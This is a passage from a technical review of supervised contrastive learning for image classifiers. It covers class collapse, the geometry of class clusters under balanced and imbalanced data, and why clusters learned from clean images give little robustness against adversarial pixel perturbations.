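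The final loss values also differ widely. On ImageNet-100, SupCon finished training at 2.35 and SINCERE at 0.11. On CIFAR-2, SupCon's loss ended close to where it began. Feeney and Hughes attribute this to the repulsion, but the high values don't mean that training went badly, because SupCon can't fall below $\log|P(i)|$. This bound is about 2.4 for the eleven positives of an average ImageNet-100 anchor and 6.2 for the 512 of a CIFAR-2 anchor. At the start of training, when all similarities are about equal, the loss is about 6.9. SINCERE's values span a wider range, and Feeney and Hughes advise refitting the weights of the other terms when it replaces SupCon in a combined loss.

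SINCERE's clear advantage over SupCon was in transfer learning. Feeney and Hughes froze encoders trained on ImageNet-100 and fitted linear classifiers on six other datasets. SINCERE beat SupCon on all six, with gains ranging from 0.7 points on textures (51.41% against 50.73%) to 6.3 on aircraft and 6.9 on cars (53.04% against 46.14%). ε-SupInfoNCE with a tuned margin of 0.25 beat SINCERE on pets and textures but did worse on the other four. Feeney and Hughes used 32 by 32 pixel images because training at that size already took a week on their hardware, so it is unclear whether the gains would be as large at the full resolution that Khosla and colleagues used.

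## The clusters the loss produces

*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) shows that if training minimizes the SupCon loss, the embeddings of all training images in a class converge to a single point on the sphere, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. The convergence within each class is known as class collapse.

### The arrangement with the lowest loss

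Points spaced like this form a regular simplex. Two classes sit at opposite ends of a diameter, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. If there are $C$ classes and $\mu_c$ is the point for class $c$, then

$$\|\mu_c\| = 1, \qquad \sum_c \mu_c = 0, \qquad \mu_c\cdot\mu_{c'} = -\frac{1}{C-1} \;\text{ for } c \neq c'.$$

With ten classes, the cosine similarity between two class points is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees. With a hundred classes it is −0.01, so the classes are almost at right angles.

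Graf and colleagues prove this for training sets with the same number of images in every class. The embedding also needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, because the simplex doesn't fit into fewer, and the encoder has to be flexible enough to put each training image anywhere on the sphere. They leave out the projection head and apply the loss to the encoder's scaled output. The result holds at any temperature.

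The dimension condition fails in some well-known cases. Khosla and colleagues' ImageNet embeddings, for example, had 128 dimensions for 1,000 classes, far too few to meet it. Graf and colleagues' lower bound on the loss still holds there, but no arrangement reaches it, and finding the best arrangement is much harder.

The argument is short for a batch with exactly $m$ views of each class. Let $a_i$ be the average similarity between anchor $i$ and its positives, and $b_i$ the average similarity between the anchor and its negatives. The exponential function is convex, so replacing each similarity in the denominator by its group's average can only lower the loss:

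$$\mathcal{L}_i \;\ge\; \log\left((m-1) + (C-1)\,m\,\exp\left(\frac{b_i-a_i}{\tau}\right)\right).$$

The right-hand side is also convex in $b_i - a_i$, so the same step works for the average over anchors, with $a$ and $b$ as the overall averages. The task is now to make $a - b$ as large as possible. The average $a$ can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if every class has collapsed. To limit $b$, add up all the embeddings and take the squared length of the sum, which can't be negative. Multiplying it out gives

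$$1 + (m-1)\,a + (C-1)\,m\,b \;\ge\; 0.$$

When $a = 1$, $b$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$. A smaller $a$ never allows a larger gap $a - b$, so the gap is at most $C/(C-1)$. If all the similarities between classes are equal, only the collapsed simplex attains this value.

Real batches rarely contain equal numbers from every class, which makes the full proof harder. The best arrangement differs from batch to batch, so one can't minimise the loss one batch at a time. Graf and colleagues instead group all combinations of batch and class by how many members of the class the batch contains. They apply the convexity step within each group and then count how the similarities add up across batches. Because the whole training set is balanced, the counts are symmetric and the simplex again gives the minimum loss. As a check, they took twelve points in three classes on a circle and minimised the loss over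 all 167,960 possible batches of nine. The average batch loss ended at 12.12016, against a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

Putting the largest gap into the bound gives the value of the loss at the optimum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\min} = \log\left((m-1) + (C-1)\,m\,\exp\left(-\frac{C}{(C-1)\,\tau}\right)\right).$$

For ten classes, ten views per class and a temperature of 0.1, the negatives contribute only 0.001 to the sum inside the logarithm, so perfect clusters still have a SupCon loss of about $\log 9$, or 2.197. If all similarities were equal, the loss would be $\log 99$, or 4.595. At a temperature of 1, the negatives contribute 29.6 and the minimum loss rises to 3.65, which makes loss values hard to compare between runs with different temperatures or batch compositions. SINCERE, which drops the other positives from the denominator, has a loss of 0.001 for the same clusters at a temperature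 of 0.1.

### How close trained networks come

Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the SupCon loss. The loss summed over a batch of 256 was 824.731 after 100,000 steps and 824.523 after 500,000, close to the optimum of 824.487. The theorem only covers the exact minimum, so a loss this close to it doesn't by itself guarantee that the classes have nearly collapsed. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) partly addresses this by proving, for a supervised loss associated with contrastive training, that any nearly optimal representation has nearly collapsed classes, spaced almost like the vertices of a simplex.

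Graf and colleagues prove that collapse is also optimal for cross-entropy, with the same arrangement of classes, if the features have limited length. In practice, the SupCon networks came closer to this arrangement than the cross-entropy networks, with tighter and more evenly spaced classes, and also classified test images better.

One deviation from the simplex on CIFAR-10 comes from the architecture. A standard ResNet encoder ends with an operation that replaces negative values with zero, so the similarity between two class means can't be negative. The simplex requires a similarity of −0.11 for ten classes but only −0.01 for a hundred, where the discrepancy is too small to notice.

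The assumption of a fully flexible encoder also has limits. When Graf and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the number of steps needed to fit them grew roughly in proportion to the share of random labels under cross-entropy, but much faster under SupCon. With more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, the SupCon network never reached zero training error. They suggest that under SupCon each wrong label creates conflicts with all the other members of the class it names, whereas under cross-entropy it affects only one image.

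### What collapse costs

Suppose someone trains a network to tell animals from vehicles and later wants to use its frozen features to tell cats from dogs. If all animals have the same embedding, the average cat coincides with the average dog, and a classifier based on those averages can't tell them apart. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Perfectly Balanced* that the error on subclasses then approaches 100% as the datasets grow. They count a prediction as correct only if the right subclass gets clearly more probability than the wrong one, so a tie counts as an error. Under ordinary accuracy, breaking ties between two subclasses at random would give an error of about 50%.

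They tested this by training a network on coarse labels, freezing it and fitting a linear classifier to the fine labels. The training loss for every network also included a cross-entropy term on the coarse labels. The table gives accuracy on the fine labels in per cent, with the numbers of coarse and fine classes in brackets. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (2, 10) | CIFAR-100 (20, 100) | TinyImageNet (67, 200) |
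|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised contrastive loss | 77.6 | 60.5 | 44.9 |
| SupCon | 51.8 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| SupCon + within-class term | 77.1 | 58.7 | 45.8 |
| Autoencoder alone | 71.4 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| SupCon + both (THANOS) | 79.1 | 65.0 | 49.6 |

SupCon trails the self-supervised loss by 26 points on CIFAR-10, where each coarse label covers five fine classes on average, but by only one point on TinyImageNet, where each covers three. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of coarse classes, since collapse is easier to reach with fewer of them.

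Collapse appears to do much less harm in ordinary transfer, where SupCon performs about as well as cross-entropy and SimCLR after fine-tuning. Khosla and colleagues relate this result to earlier findings that architecture is the most important factor in transfer. Fine-tuning is also a milder test than training a linear classifier on frozen features, because it retrains the encoder, which can then relearn distinctions that collapse has removed.

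The projection head also gives some protection, because the encoder's output before the head can stay useful even when the embeddings have nearly collapsed.

### Keeping some spread within a class

The within-class term in the table is Chen, Fu and colleagues' first remedy. For each anchor, it uses an altered copy of the same picture as the positive and other pictures of its class as the negatives, which pushes the members of a class apart. The full loss is $(1-\alpha)$ times a supervised contrastive term plus $\alpha$ times the within-class term. Their supervised term leaves the other positives out of the denominator, as SINCERE later did. For two classes, they prove that at some values of $\alpha$ above 2/3, a partly spread arrangement has a lower loss than either full collapse or a uniform spread over the sphere. They compare only a simple family of arrangements, with two points per class,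 so this doesn't establish the optimum.

Spreading out the embeddings within a class doesn't by itself make subclasses recognisable. If the encoder is flexible enough, swapping the embeddings of a cat and a horse within the animal class leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss requires cats to lie near other cats. Chen, Fu and colleagues show that subclass error depends on how tightly each subclass clusters relative to the spread of its class. Data augmentation helps because it ties each picture to its altered copies, and removing it lowered accuracy by 35.4 points.

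Their second remedy is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, so it must keep details that the class label doesn't require. They append its features to the encoder's. The combination, THANOS, beat SupCon by 11.1 points on average over five datasets. But the contrastive part accounts for only some of the gain, because on CIFAR-100 the autoencoder alone scored four points more than SupCon with the within-class term.

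The improved "robustness" in the paper's subtitle refers to accuracy on the subgroup of a class that the model classifies least accurately, not to resistance to adversarial attacks. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, THANOS reached 89.4% on this measure, compared with 66.1% for SupCon. On a set of skin lesion images, THANOS did slightly worse than SupCon.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, study a simpler remedy: mixing SupCon with the ordinary self-supervised loss. Their loss gives weight $1-\alpha$ to pairs of different pictures from one class and weight $\alpha$ to pairs of views of one picture. In both parts, every view in the batch stays in the denominator. For $C$ classes with $n$ pictures each, they prove that the optimal embeddings avoid collapse if and only if

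$$\alpha > \frac{Cn - 1 + E}{Cn - n + nE}, \qquad E = \exp\left(\frac{C}{(C-1)\,\tau}\right).$$

The required weight depends heavily on the temperature $\tau$. With ten classes and many pictures per class, the weight is 0.804 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.549 at $\tau = 0.5$. At $\tau = 0.1$ with 200 pictures per class, the formula gives 0.005.

The threshold stays above $1/n$ at every temperature. At a weight of exactly $1/n$, the mixed loss treats all same-class views alike, nearly as SupCon does, so the result agrees with Graf and colleagues' proof that SupCon collapses at every temperature. It also shows that at the usual $\tau = 0.1$, a little extra weight on a picture's own views is enough to prevent collapse.

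The proof requires an embedding with almost as many dimensions as there are pictures, but Lee and colleagues found the predicted spread still matched their measurements on CIFAR-10 with 128 dimensions. They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 at $\tau = 0.1$ and fitted linear classifiers for eleven other tasks. Within-class variance is the mean squared distance of the embeddings from their class mean, and it can't exceed 1.

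| Weight $\alpha$ | Within-class variance | Average transfer accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06 |

Preventing collapse improved the result by about one point here, and training without labels lowered it by five. The encoder evidently kept most of the useful information even when the embeddings had nearly collapsed. Lee and colleagues recommend a moderate amount of variance, but how much is moderate depends on the task. When they transferred from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the best values were roughly between 0.4 and 0.8.

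They also criticise Chen, Fu and colleagues' within-class term because, on its own, it can reach its minimum with same-class embeddings further apart than embeddings of different classes. This is a good reason not to give the term too much weight, but it doesn't show that the combined loss fails at a well-chosen weight. The term helped in the coarse-label experiments.

### Unequal class sizes

If some classes have many more images than others, each class still collapses to a point at the minimum of the SupCon loss, but the points are no longer equally spaced. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026) proves this for every temperature, provided the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. The angle between two classes depends only on their sizes, and small classes lie closer together.

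Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, trace the distortion to the negatives. Every negative counts once in the denominator, so most of the repulsion comes from the frequent classes. All anchors move away from those classes, and the rare classes crowd together in the rest of the sphere. Their loss, BCL, averages over each class in the denominator so that every class counts equally. It also adds a learned representative of each class to every batch so that no class is missing. Zhu and colleagues claim to prove that this restores the regular simplex.

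Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026) prove in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* that it doesn't. BCL balances the negatives of each anchor but still sums the loss over all anchors, so a class with a thousand images has a thousand times the weight of a class with one. Training can then lower the total loss by improving the position of a frequent class at the expense of the rare ones.

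The effect appears in an example with three classes of 1,000, 10 and 1 images. Under BCL at a temperature of 1, every anchor has a loss of 0.369 when the classes form a regular simplex. Moving both rare classes to the point opposite the frequent one lowers the loss to 0.240 for each of the 1,000 frequent images and raises it to 0.759 for each of the 11 rare ones. The total loss falls by about 125, even though two classes now share a point. With equal class sizes, the same move would raise the total.

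Jeong and colleagues correct this by averaging the anchor losses within each class and then over the classes. They prove that the optimum of the resulting loss, FBCL, is the regular simplex. The proof assumes that every batch contains every class, so in practice they rely on BCL's learned representatives. They compared the losses on ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class, and trained a cross-entropy classifier on the same encoder each time. The columns group classes by number of training images.

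| Loss | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 65.8% | 53.3% | 36.1% | 55.8% |
| BCL | 65.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% | 56.0% |
| FBCL | 66.4% | 54.1% | 37.5% | 56.6% |

FBCL does best in every column, and the rarest classes gain most. Its overall gain over SupCon is 0.8 points, and the SupCon result has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The self-supervised loss reached 55.2% in the same set-up, so the choice of contrastive loss matters little here. The cross-entropy classifier, which already corrects for class frequency, probably accounts for most of the accuracy.

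Imbalance harms SupCon far more when there are only two classes. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained SupCon on pairs of plant, insect and mammal groups. Accuracy on balanced test sets was over 90% when the training classes were equal in size, but fell to between 50% and 60% when the rarer class made up 5% or 1% of the training data, where guessing would give 50%. At high imbalance, all embeddings from both classes gathered in one small region.

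For two classes, the loss is lowest when they lie at opposite points, whatever their sizes, so a single shared point isn't the minimum. The more likely problem is that separating the classes barely lowers the loss when one of them is rare. In a balanced batch of 1,024 views at a temperature of 0.1, moving from a single shared point to two opposite points lowers the average loss by 0.69. If only ten of the views come from the rare class, the same move lowers it by only 0.06, because nearly everything in the denominator is already a positive.

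Mildenberger and colleagues propose two remedies. One uses SupCon only for the rare class and the self-supervised loss for the common one. The other fixes two points at opposite ends of the sphere and pulls each class toward its own point. They report that these remedies improve on SupCon by up to 35% and on the leading methods for unbalanced data by up to 5%.

### Points around the training images

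Graf and colleagues' theorem describes only the embeddings of training inputs. They treat these embeddings as points that can be placed anywhere on the sphere, regardless of the input images, so the theorem does not constrain the encoder's output on any other input.

Reaching the minimum of the SupCon loss can't show how far an attacker's small pixel changes would move an embedding. Two encoders can both map every training picture of a cat to one point and every training picture of a truck to another. The first might also map every picture within an attacker's budget of a training cat to the cat point, while the second maps some of those slightly altered cats to the truck point. If they agree on all the training inputs, they have the same loss, and both can be at its minimum. The training inputs include crops and colour shifts, so the loss does constrain the encoder there, but these are random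 and not selected the way an attacker would select pixel changes.

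## Why clusters learned from clean images fail under attack

Well-separated clusters of clean images make a classifier robust only if an attacker can't move an image's embedding very far. A short calculation shows how far the embedding can move without the image being misclassified, but SupCon training on clean images does nothing to keep attacks within that distance.

### How far an embedding can move before the label changes

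Suppose a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. An image of class $y$ has the embedding $z$, and its adversarial version has the embedding $z'$. Three distances matter. Every clean embedding lies within $r$ of its class centre, an attack moves an embedding by at most $s$, and any two class centres $\mu_k$ are at least $D$ apart. The triangle inequality then limits how far $z'$ can be from its own centre and how close it can be to any other centre $\mu_k$:

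$$\|z'-\mu_y\| \le \|z-\mu_y\| + \|z'-z\| \le r+s, \qquad \|z'-\mu_k\| \ge \|\mu_y-\mu_k\| - \|z'-\mu_y\| \ge D-(r+s).$$

The image's own centre is certain to be the nearest if $r+s$ is less than $D-(r+s)$, which gives the condition

$$r+s < \frac{D}{2}.$$

For $C$ equally spaced classes at the corners of a simplex, $D=\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$, which is about 1.49 for ten classes and 1.42 for a hundred. With ten classes and $r=0.3$, the prediction is safe as long as attacks move embeddings by less than about 0.445, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between the clean and adversarial embeddings. Full class collapse ($r=0$) raises the limit to 0.745. Better clusters can't raise it further, because the simplex already gives the largest possible $D$. Two points on the sphere can be as far as 2 apart, so a strong enough attack can change the prediction even when the clusters are perfect.

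The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An embedding can move away from all the other centres without changing its label, and straight-line distances slightly understate how far it can move on a sphere before the label changes. In a fully collapsed ten-class arrangement, the label first changes at a distance of 0.816 rather than 0.745. But attackers choose the direction of movement, so they will look for the shortest way across a boundary.

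The same reasoning applies to many networks that end in a linear layer. If all the centres have the same length, the nearest centre is also the one with the largest dot product with the embedding, so a linear layer whose weights are the class centres makes the same predictions as the nearest-centre rule. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how networks trained for a long time with cross-entropy approach this arrangement on their training images. In networks with a projection head, $r$, $s$ and $D$ must describe the encoder's output, because the final classifier uses that output.

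SupCon training on clean images reduces $r$ and increases $D$, but no term in the loss depends on $s$.

### Plain SupCon under attack

In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested SupCon without adversarial training as a baseline for AFA, their method for training against perturbed images. They attacked a ResNet-18 with PGD-20 and AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ordinary adversarial training for comparison.

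| Test images | SupCon | Cross-entropy | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.44 | 92.87 | 83.77 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 17.90 | 0 | 49.18 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.02 | 0 | 38.15 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 65.99 | 75.05 | 57.69 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 0.02 | 0 | 25.78 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 0.08 | 0.02 | 14.57 |

On CIFAR-10, SupCon keeps 17.90% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 0.02% under AutoAttack, so the PGD-20 result overstates its robustness. PGD probably failed to find adversarial examples that exist, as Croce and Hein found it can when a network is very confident. Tight clusters could make a network that confident, but Park and colleagues did not check whether they did here.

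SupCon's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is nine points below cross-entropy's, whereas Khosla and colleagues found SupCon slightly ahead with a larger network. Park and colleagues trained SupCon with the settings they had chosen for AFA, including a temperature of 0.5, so better tuning would probably raise its clean accuracy. Tuning seems unlikely to fix its robust accuracy, which is close to zero on both datasets.

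Training only a final linear classifier on adversarial examples can't repair the network, because the weakness is in the encoder. In their ablation, Park and colleagues trained an encoder with the SupCon loss alone, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to PGD examples. Accuracy was 0% under attack and only 31.51% on clean images.

They also estimated each network's sensitivity by searching within the attack budget for the largest ratio of output change to pixel change. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 0.207 for SupCon, 0.032 for cross-entropy and 0.009 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the ratios were 0.488, 0.269 and 0.049. SupCon was the most sensitive on both datasets. This is only indirect evidence about $s$, because the ratio describes the output of the whole network and the search may miss the true maximum.

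### Natural corruptions

SupCon does help a little against image corruption that isn't designed to fool the network. ImageNet-C is a version of the ImageNet test set with added noise, blur, compression and similar faults. Its main score, the mean corruption error, averages the errors over all corruptions and severities, scaled so that AlexNet, an early image network, scores 100. Khosla and colleagues found that replacing cross-entropy with SupCon lowered this error from 68.6 to 67.2 for ResNet-50 and from 52.4 to 50.6 for ResNet-200.

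Some of that improvement could come from SupCon's higher clean accuracy. The relative corruption error corrects for this by measuring how much worse a network does on corrupted images than on clean ones. It also fell, from 96.2 to 94.6 for ResNet-50 and from 69.1 to 66.5 for ResNet-200, so SupCon seems to make networks slightly more robust to corruption.

*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence. Ranabhat and colleagues added the SupCon loss to cross-entropy instead of replacing it. They hoped that comparing different members of a class would teach a ResNet-18 to rely on shape, which corruptions tend to preserve, rather than on texture. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five severities. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 68.33% to 69.13%, but clean accuracy rose more, from 84.82% to 86.19%, so the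 gap between them grew slightly, from 16.5 to 17.1 points. The network classified better overall but was no less sensitive to corruption, and they did not measure whether it relied more on shape.

The results also differed by type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 70.89% to 71.74% on blurred images and from 74.66% to 76.37% on JPEG-compressed images, but fell from 45.07% to 42.59% on images with Gaussian noise. The baseline is also weak, since it was eight points less accurate on clean images than Park and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy.

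Corruptions test how far an embedding moves under changes chosen without reference to the network, while an attack tests the worst movement within the budget. A network can do well on corruptions and fail completely under attack, so gains on corruption benchmarks are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

### Where attacked features end up

Su and colleagues tested clean clusters in the best possible case. They trained two convolutional networks with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long after the networks had fitted every training image. This brings the training features close to a collapsed simplex, the arrangement that also minimises the SupCon loss. The researchers then attacked the training images, for which $r$ is close to zero and $D$ is close to its maximum.

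Under ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255, the attacked features of a class no longer gathered at one point, and the class means no longer formed a simplex. Su and colleagues then ran targeted attacks, which push each image towards a chosen wrong class, and spread the targets evenly over the classes. The attacked features landed almost exactly in the direction of the target class's centre. With ten classes, this means they moved about 1.49 on the unit sphere, twice what even a fully collapsed class is guaranteed to tolerate.

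The result shows that a network can arrange its training images in a nearly ideal way and still have no robustness around those same images. Earlier work had claimed that this arrangement, called neural collapse in ordinary classifiers, helps against attacks. These networks were not trained with SupCon, so the result is not direct evidence about SupCon features.

After adversarial training, by contrast, the clean and attacked features each formed a simplex, and the two simplices coincided, although the clusters were looser than after ordinary training. A nearest-centre classifier built from these features was also robust. The adversarially trained networks have a larger $r$ but a much smaller $s$. Networks trained with TRADES showed much less collapse while fitting the training images equally well, so tight clusters don't seem to be necessary for robustness either.

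Park and colleagues found the same pattern on test images when they compared each network's prediction with the label of the nearest training image in feature space. For the cross-entropy network on CIFAR-10, the two agreed on 96.54% of clean images and 99.99% of attacked ones, although the network misclassified every attacked image. Attacked features evidently lie well inside the wrong class's cluster, not just across its border. After adversarial training, agreement under attack was 67.95%.

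### Separation, clustering and alignment

Park and colleagues propose a stricter description of good clusters, made up of three definitions and based on distances between individual images rather than on class centres. They write half the distance between classes as $r$, but this report uses $\rho$ to distinguish it from the cluster radius above.

- Data are **$\rho$-separated** if any two images from different classes are at least $2\rho$ apart.
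- Data are **$R$-clustered** if any two images from the same class are at most $2R$ apart.
- Data are **$R$-aligned** if they satisfy both with $\rho > R$.

In aligned data, every image is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training image. In aligned data, a training image of the right class lies at most $2R$ away, and all those of the wrong classes lie further away, at a distance of at least $2\rho$. The classifier therefore makes no errors, which proves the lemma.

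The lemma covers attacks only if the adversarial inputs are part of the data that satisfy the definition. Clean alignment says nothing about them. The triangle inequality gives the corresponding condition when a nearest-neighbour classifier compares an attacked image with clean training images. The image lies at most $2r+s$ from those of its own class and at least $D-2r-s$ from the others, so the prediction holds if

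$$2r+s < \frac{D}{2}.$$

With ten equally spaced classes and $r=0.3$, this limits $s$ to 0.145, about a third of the limit for a nearest-centre classifier.

Park and colleagues also argue that densely packed training images can make up for more scattered test images. If every class lies in a ball of radius $R$ and its training images lie within a smaller distance $R'$ of the ball's centre, they claim that $\rho > R'$ is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof assumes that each class fills its ball. The claim can fail if classes leave parts of their balls empty, because an outlying image of one class can then lie close to the centre of another class's ball, nearer to that class's training images than to its own.

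They apply the definitions first to raw pixels. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.211 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031, so no allowed perturbation can turn an image of one class into a training image of another. The data therefore leave room for a robust classifier. But images within a class can differ by the full 1.0, so the pixels are far from aligned, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using this distance is right on only 18.23% of test images. (The paper's main text lists 81.77% as the accuracy, which is actually the error rate.)

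Park and colleagues show that nearest-neighbour classification works poorly in pixel space. They conclude that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is already present in the pixels, contrary to earlier work that relied on separation alone. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because some other classifier might be both accurate and robust. It is still a good reason to look at the encoder's features.

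Park and colleagues measured the distances between those features for training images and for test images, both clean and attacked with PGD-20. The features are the encoder outputs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Each cell gives the clean value first and the attacked value second.

| Training | Closest pair from different classes | Farthest pair within a class | Network accuracy, % |
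|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.36 / 0.94 | 23.5 / 25.1 | 92.87 / 0 |
| SupCon | 3.55 / 1.45 | 19.8 / 20.9 | 93.44 / 17.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.97 / 1.48 | 22.7 / 24.6 | 83.77 / 49.18 |
| TRADES (penalty weight 6) | 1.52 / 1.46 | 22.7 / 23.4 | 80.84 / 51.23 |

On clean images, SupCon has the widest separation and the tightest classes. Under attack, its separation falls by 59%, to about cross-entropy's level on clean images. This fits the explanation that SupCon improves $r$ and $D$ but leaves $s$ unconstrained.

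None of these networks comes close to alignment, which would guarantee perfect accuracy, but a network can classify well without it. In the cross-entropy network, the farthest pair within a class is 17 times as far apart as the closest pair from different classes, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same features gets 92.65% of clean test images right.

The smallest distance between classes depends on a single extreme pair of images. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, it is a minimum over about 450 million pairs, and one mislabelled photograph could determine it. It can show that at least one image has come close to another class, but not how many have. SupCon and TRADES have nearly the same minimum under attack, 1.45 and 1.46, but their robust accuracies under PGD-20 are 17.90% and 51.23%. With adversarial training, the minimum rises under attack while accuracy falls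 by 35 points. Comparing distances across networks is also risky, because their features may differ in scale.

The smallest distance between each pair of classes is more informative. In the cross-entropy network, it ranges from 1.36 to 9.03 on clean images but only from 0.94 to 1.84 under attack, so every class has some attacked images very near every other class. With adversarial training, the upper end falls much less, from 7.96 to 5.34. However, each of these distances is measured between just two images. A better test would compare each attacked image's distance to its nearest neighbour in its own class with its distance to its nearest neighbour in any other class, as Feeney and Hughes did for clean images.

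### Clean and adversarial representations in three kinds of training

In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) asked whether the gap between clean and adversarial features depends on the type of training. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, SupCon or cross-entropy, each with and without adversarial training. They then compared clean and adversarial features layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images.

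Ghofrani and colleagues found that clean and adversarial features differed strongly in all three networks trained only on clean images, most of all near the output. Adversarial training made clean and adversarial features much more similar whichever loss was used, and it also made the three networks' features more like each other. Su and colleagues likewise found that early layers still grouped attacked images by their true class to a useful extent but later layers did not, so the effect of an attack appears to build up with depth.

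CKA compares the overall arrangement of many images and ignores rotations of the whole set. It therefore doesn't measure $s$, and a high score doesn't guarantee that each image stays near its own clean features. Ghofrani and colleagues also conclude that greater similarity improves robustness, but their evidence is a correlation. Raising the attack budget in training increased the similarity, especially in the later layers, and they did not vary the similarity separately from that budget.

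They report that SimCLR was the least robust of the three without adversarial training, and attribute this to its false negatives. When they attacked the encoder through its contrastive loss with a budget of 4/255, SupCon kept 30.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SimCLR 19.58%. At the next budget, presumably 8/255 although the table repeats the label 4/255, the figures were 12.9% and 9.61%. Guessing gives 10%, so SupCon's advantage has little practical value. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) also found, in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, that standard SimCLR is vulnerable.

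Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that self-supervised features resist perturbation better than supervised ones. Both results can be true because robustness depends on $r$, $s$ and $D$ together. Features may move less under attack and still give a less robust classifier if the classes are closer together or each class is more spread out.

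Ghofrani and colleagues' most useful results come from encoders trained on adversarial examples. In training, they gave equal weight to the contrastive loss on two ordinary views and the same loss on a clean image and its perturbed version. They then fitted a linear classifier to clean images and attacked the resulting model either through that classifier or through the encoder's contrastive loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent, with an attack budget of 8/255.

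| Training loss | Clean images | Attack on the classifier | Attack on the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.40 | 14.80 | not applicable |
| SupCon | 51.80 | 17.11 | 30.02 |
| SimCLR | 47.58 | 7.83 | 42.44 |

SupCon did slightly better than cross-entropy here. On CIFAR-10, its listed accuracies are 11.99%, 55.83% and 31.45% for budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. These entries are probably out of order, because accuracy should fall as the budget grows. If they are sorted, SupCon's accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 is 31.45%, about level with 32.52% for cross-entropy. Both are well below the 49.18% that Park and colleagues measured for adversarial training with a smaller network, which suggests that neither was trained very effectively.

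Accuracy differs much more between the two attacks than between SupCon and cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the SimCLR network kept 65.88% accuracy when the attack maximised the contrastive loss, as the attacks in its training had, but only 11.91% when the attack targeted the classifier. An encoder can therefore learn to withstand attacks on its contrastive loss while the classifier built on it remains vulnerable. Adversarially training the whole network with labels afterwards greatly improved SimCLR's robustness but made little difference to SupCon's.

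## Adding perturbed inputs as further positives

Training with SupCon on clean images does not limit how far an attack can move an embedding. The most direct fix is to add perturbed images to the batch and treat them as positives, so the loss pulls them towards the clean ones. The first versions, from 2020, used no labels, so the only adversarial positive for an image was its own perturbed copy. Labelled versions, from 2021, also used perturbed copies of other images in the same class.

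### Adversarial copies without labels

In SimCLR, the two positives are random alterations of one picture. In RoCL (robust contrastive learning), Kim and colleagues replaced one of them with a worst-case alteration. Because the method uses no labels, they search for the perturbation that maximises the contrastive loss, which makes the encoder confuse the picture with others in the batch. The encoder then learns to place this perturbed view close to another view of the same picture.

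Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, introduced AdvCL and argued that earlier methods perturbed the wrong version of the picture. Those methods attack the cropped and recoloured views, whereas an attacker at test time perturbs the whole picture. AdvCL leaves the altered views $t_1(x)$ and $t_2(x)$ alone and perturbs the original:

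$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(t_1(x),\, t_2(x),\, x+\delta\big).$$

All views of the same picture are positives for each other, and all views of other pictures are negatives. This is the SupCon formula with each picture as its own class. AdvCL adds a fourth view, $x_h$, which keeps only the high-frequency part of the picture, mainly edges and fine texture. Earlier work had linked these frequencies both to good generalisation and to the changes attackers make.

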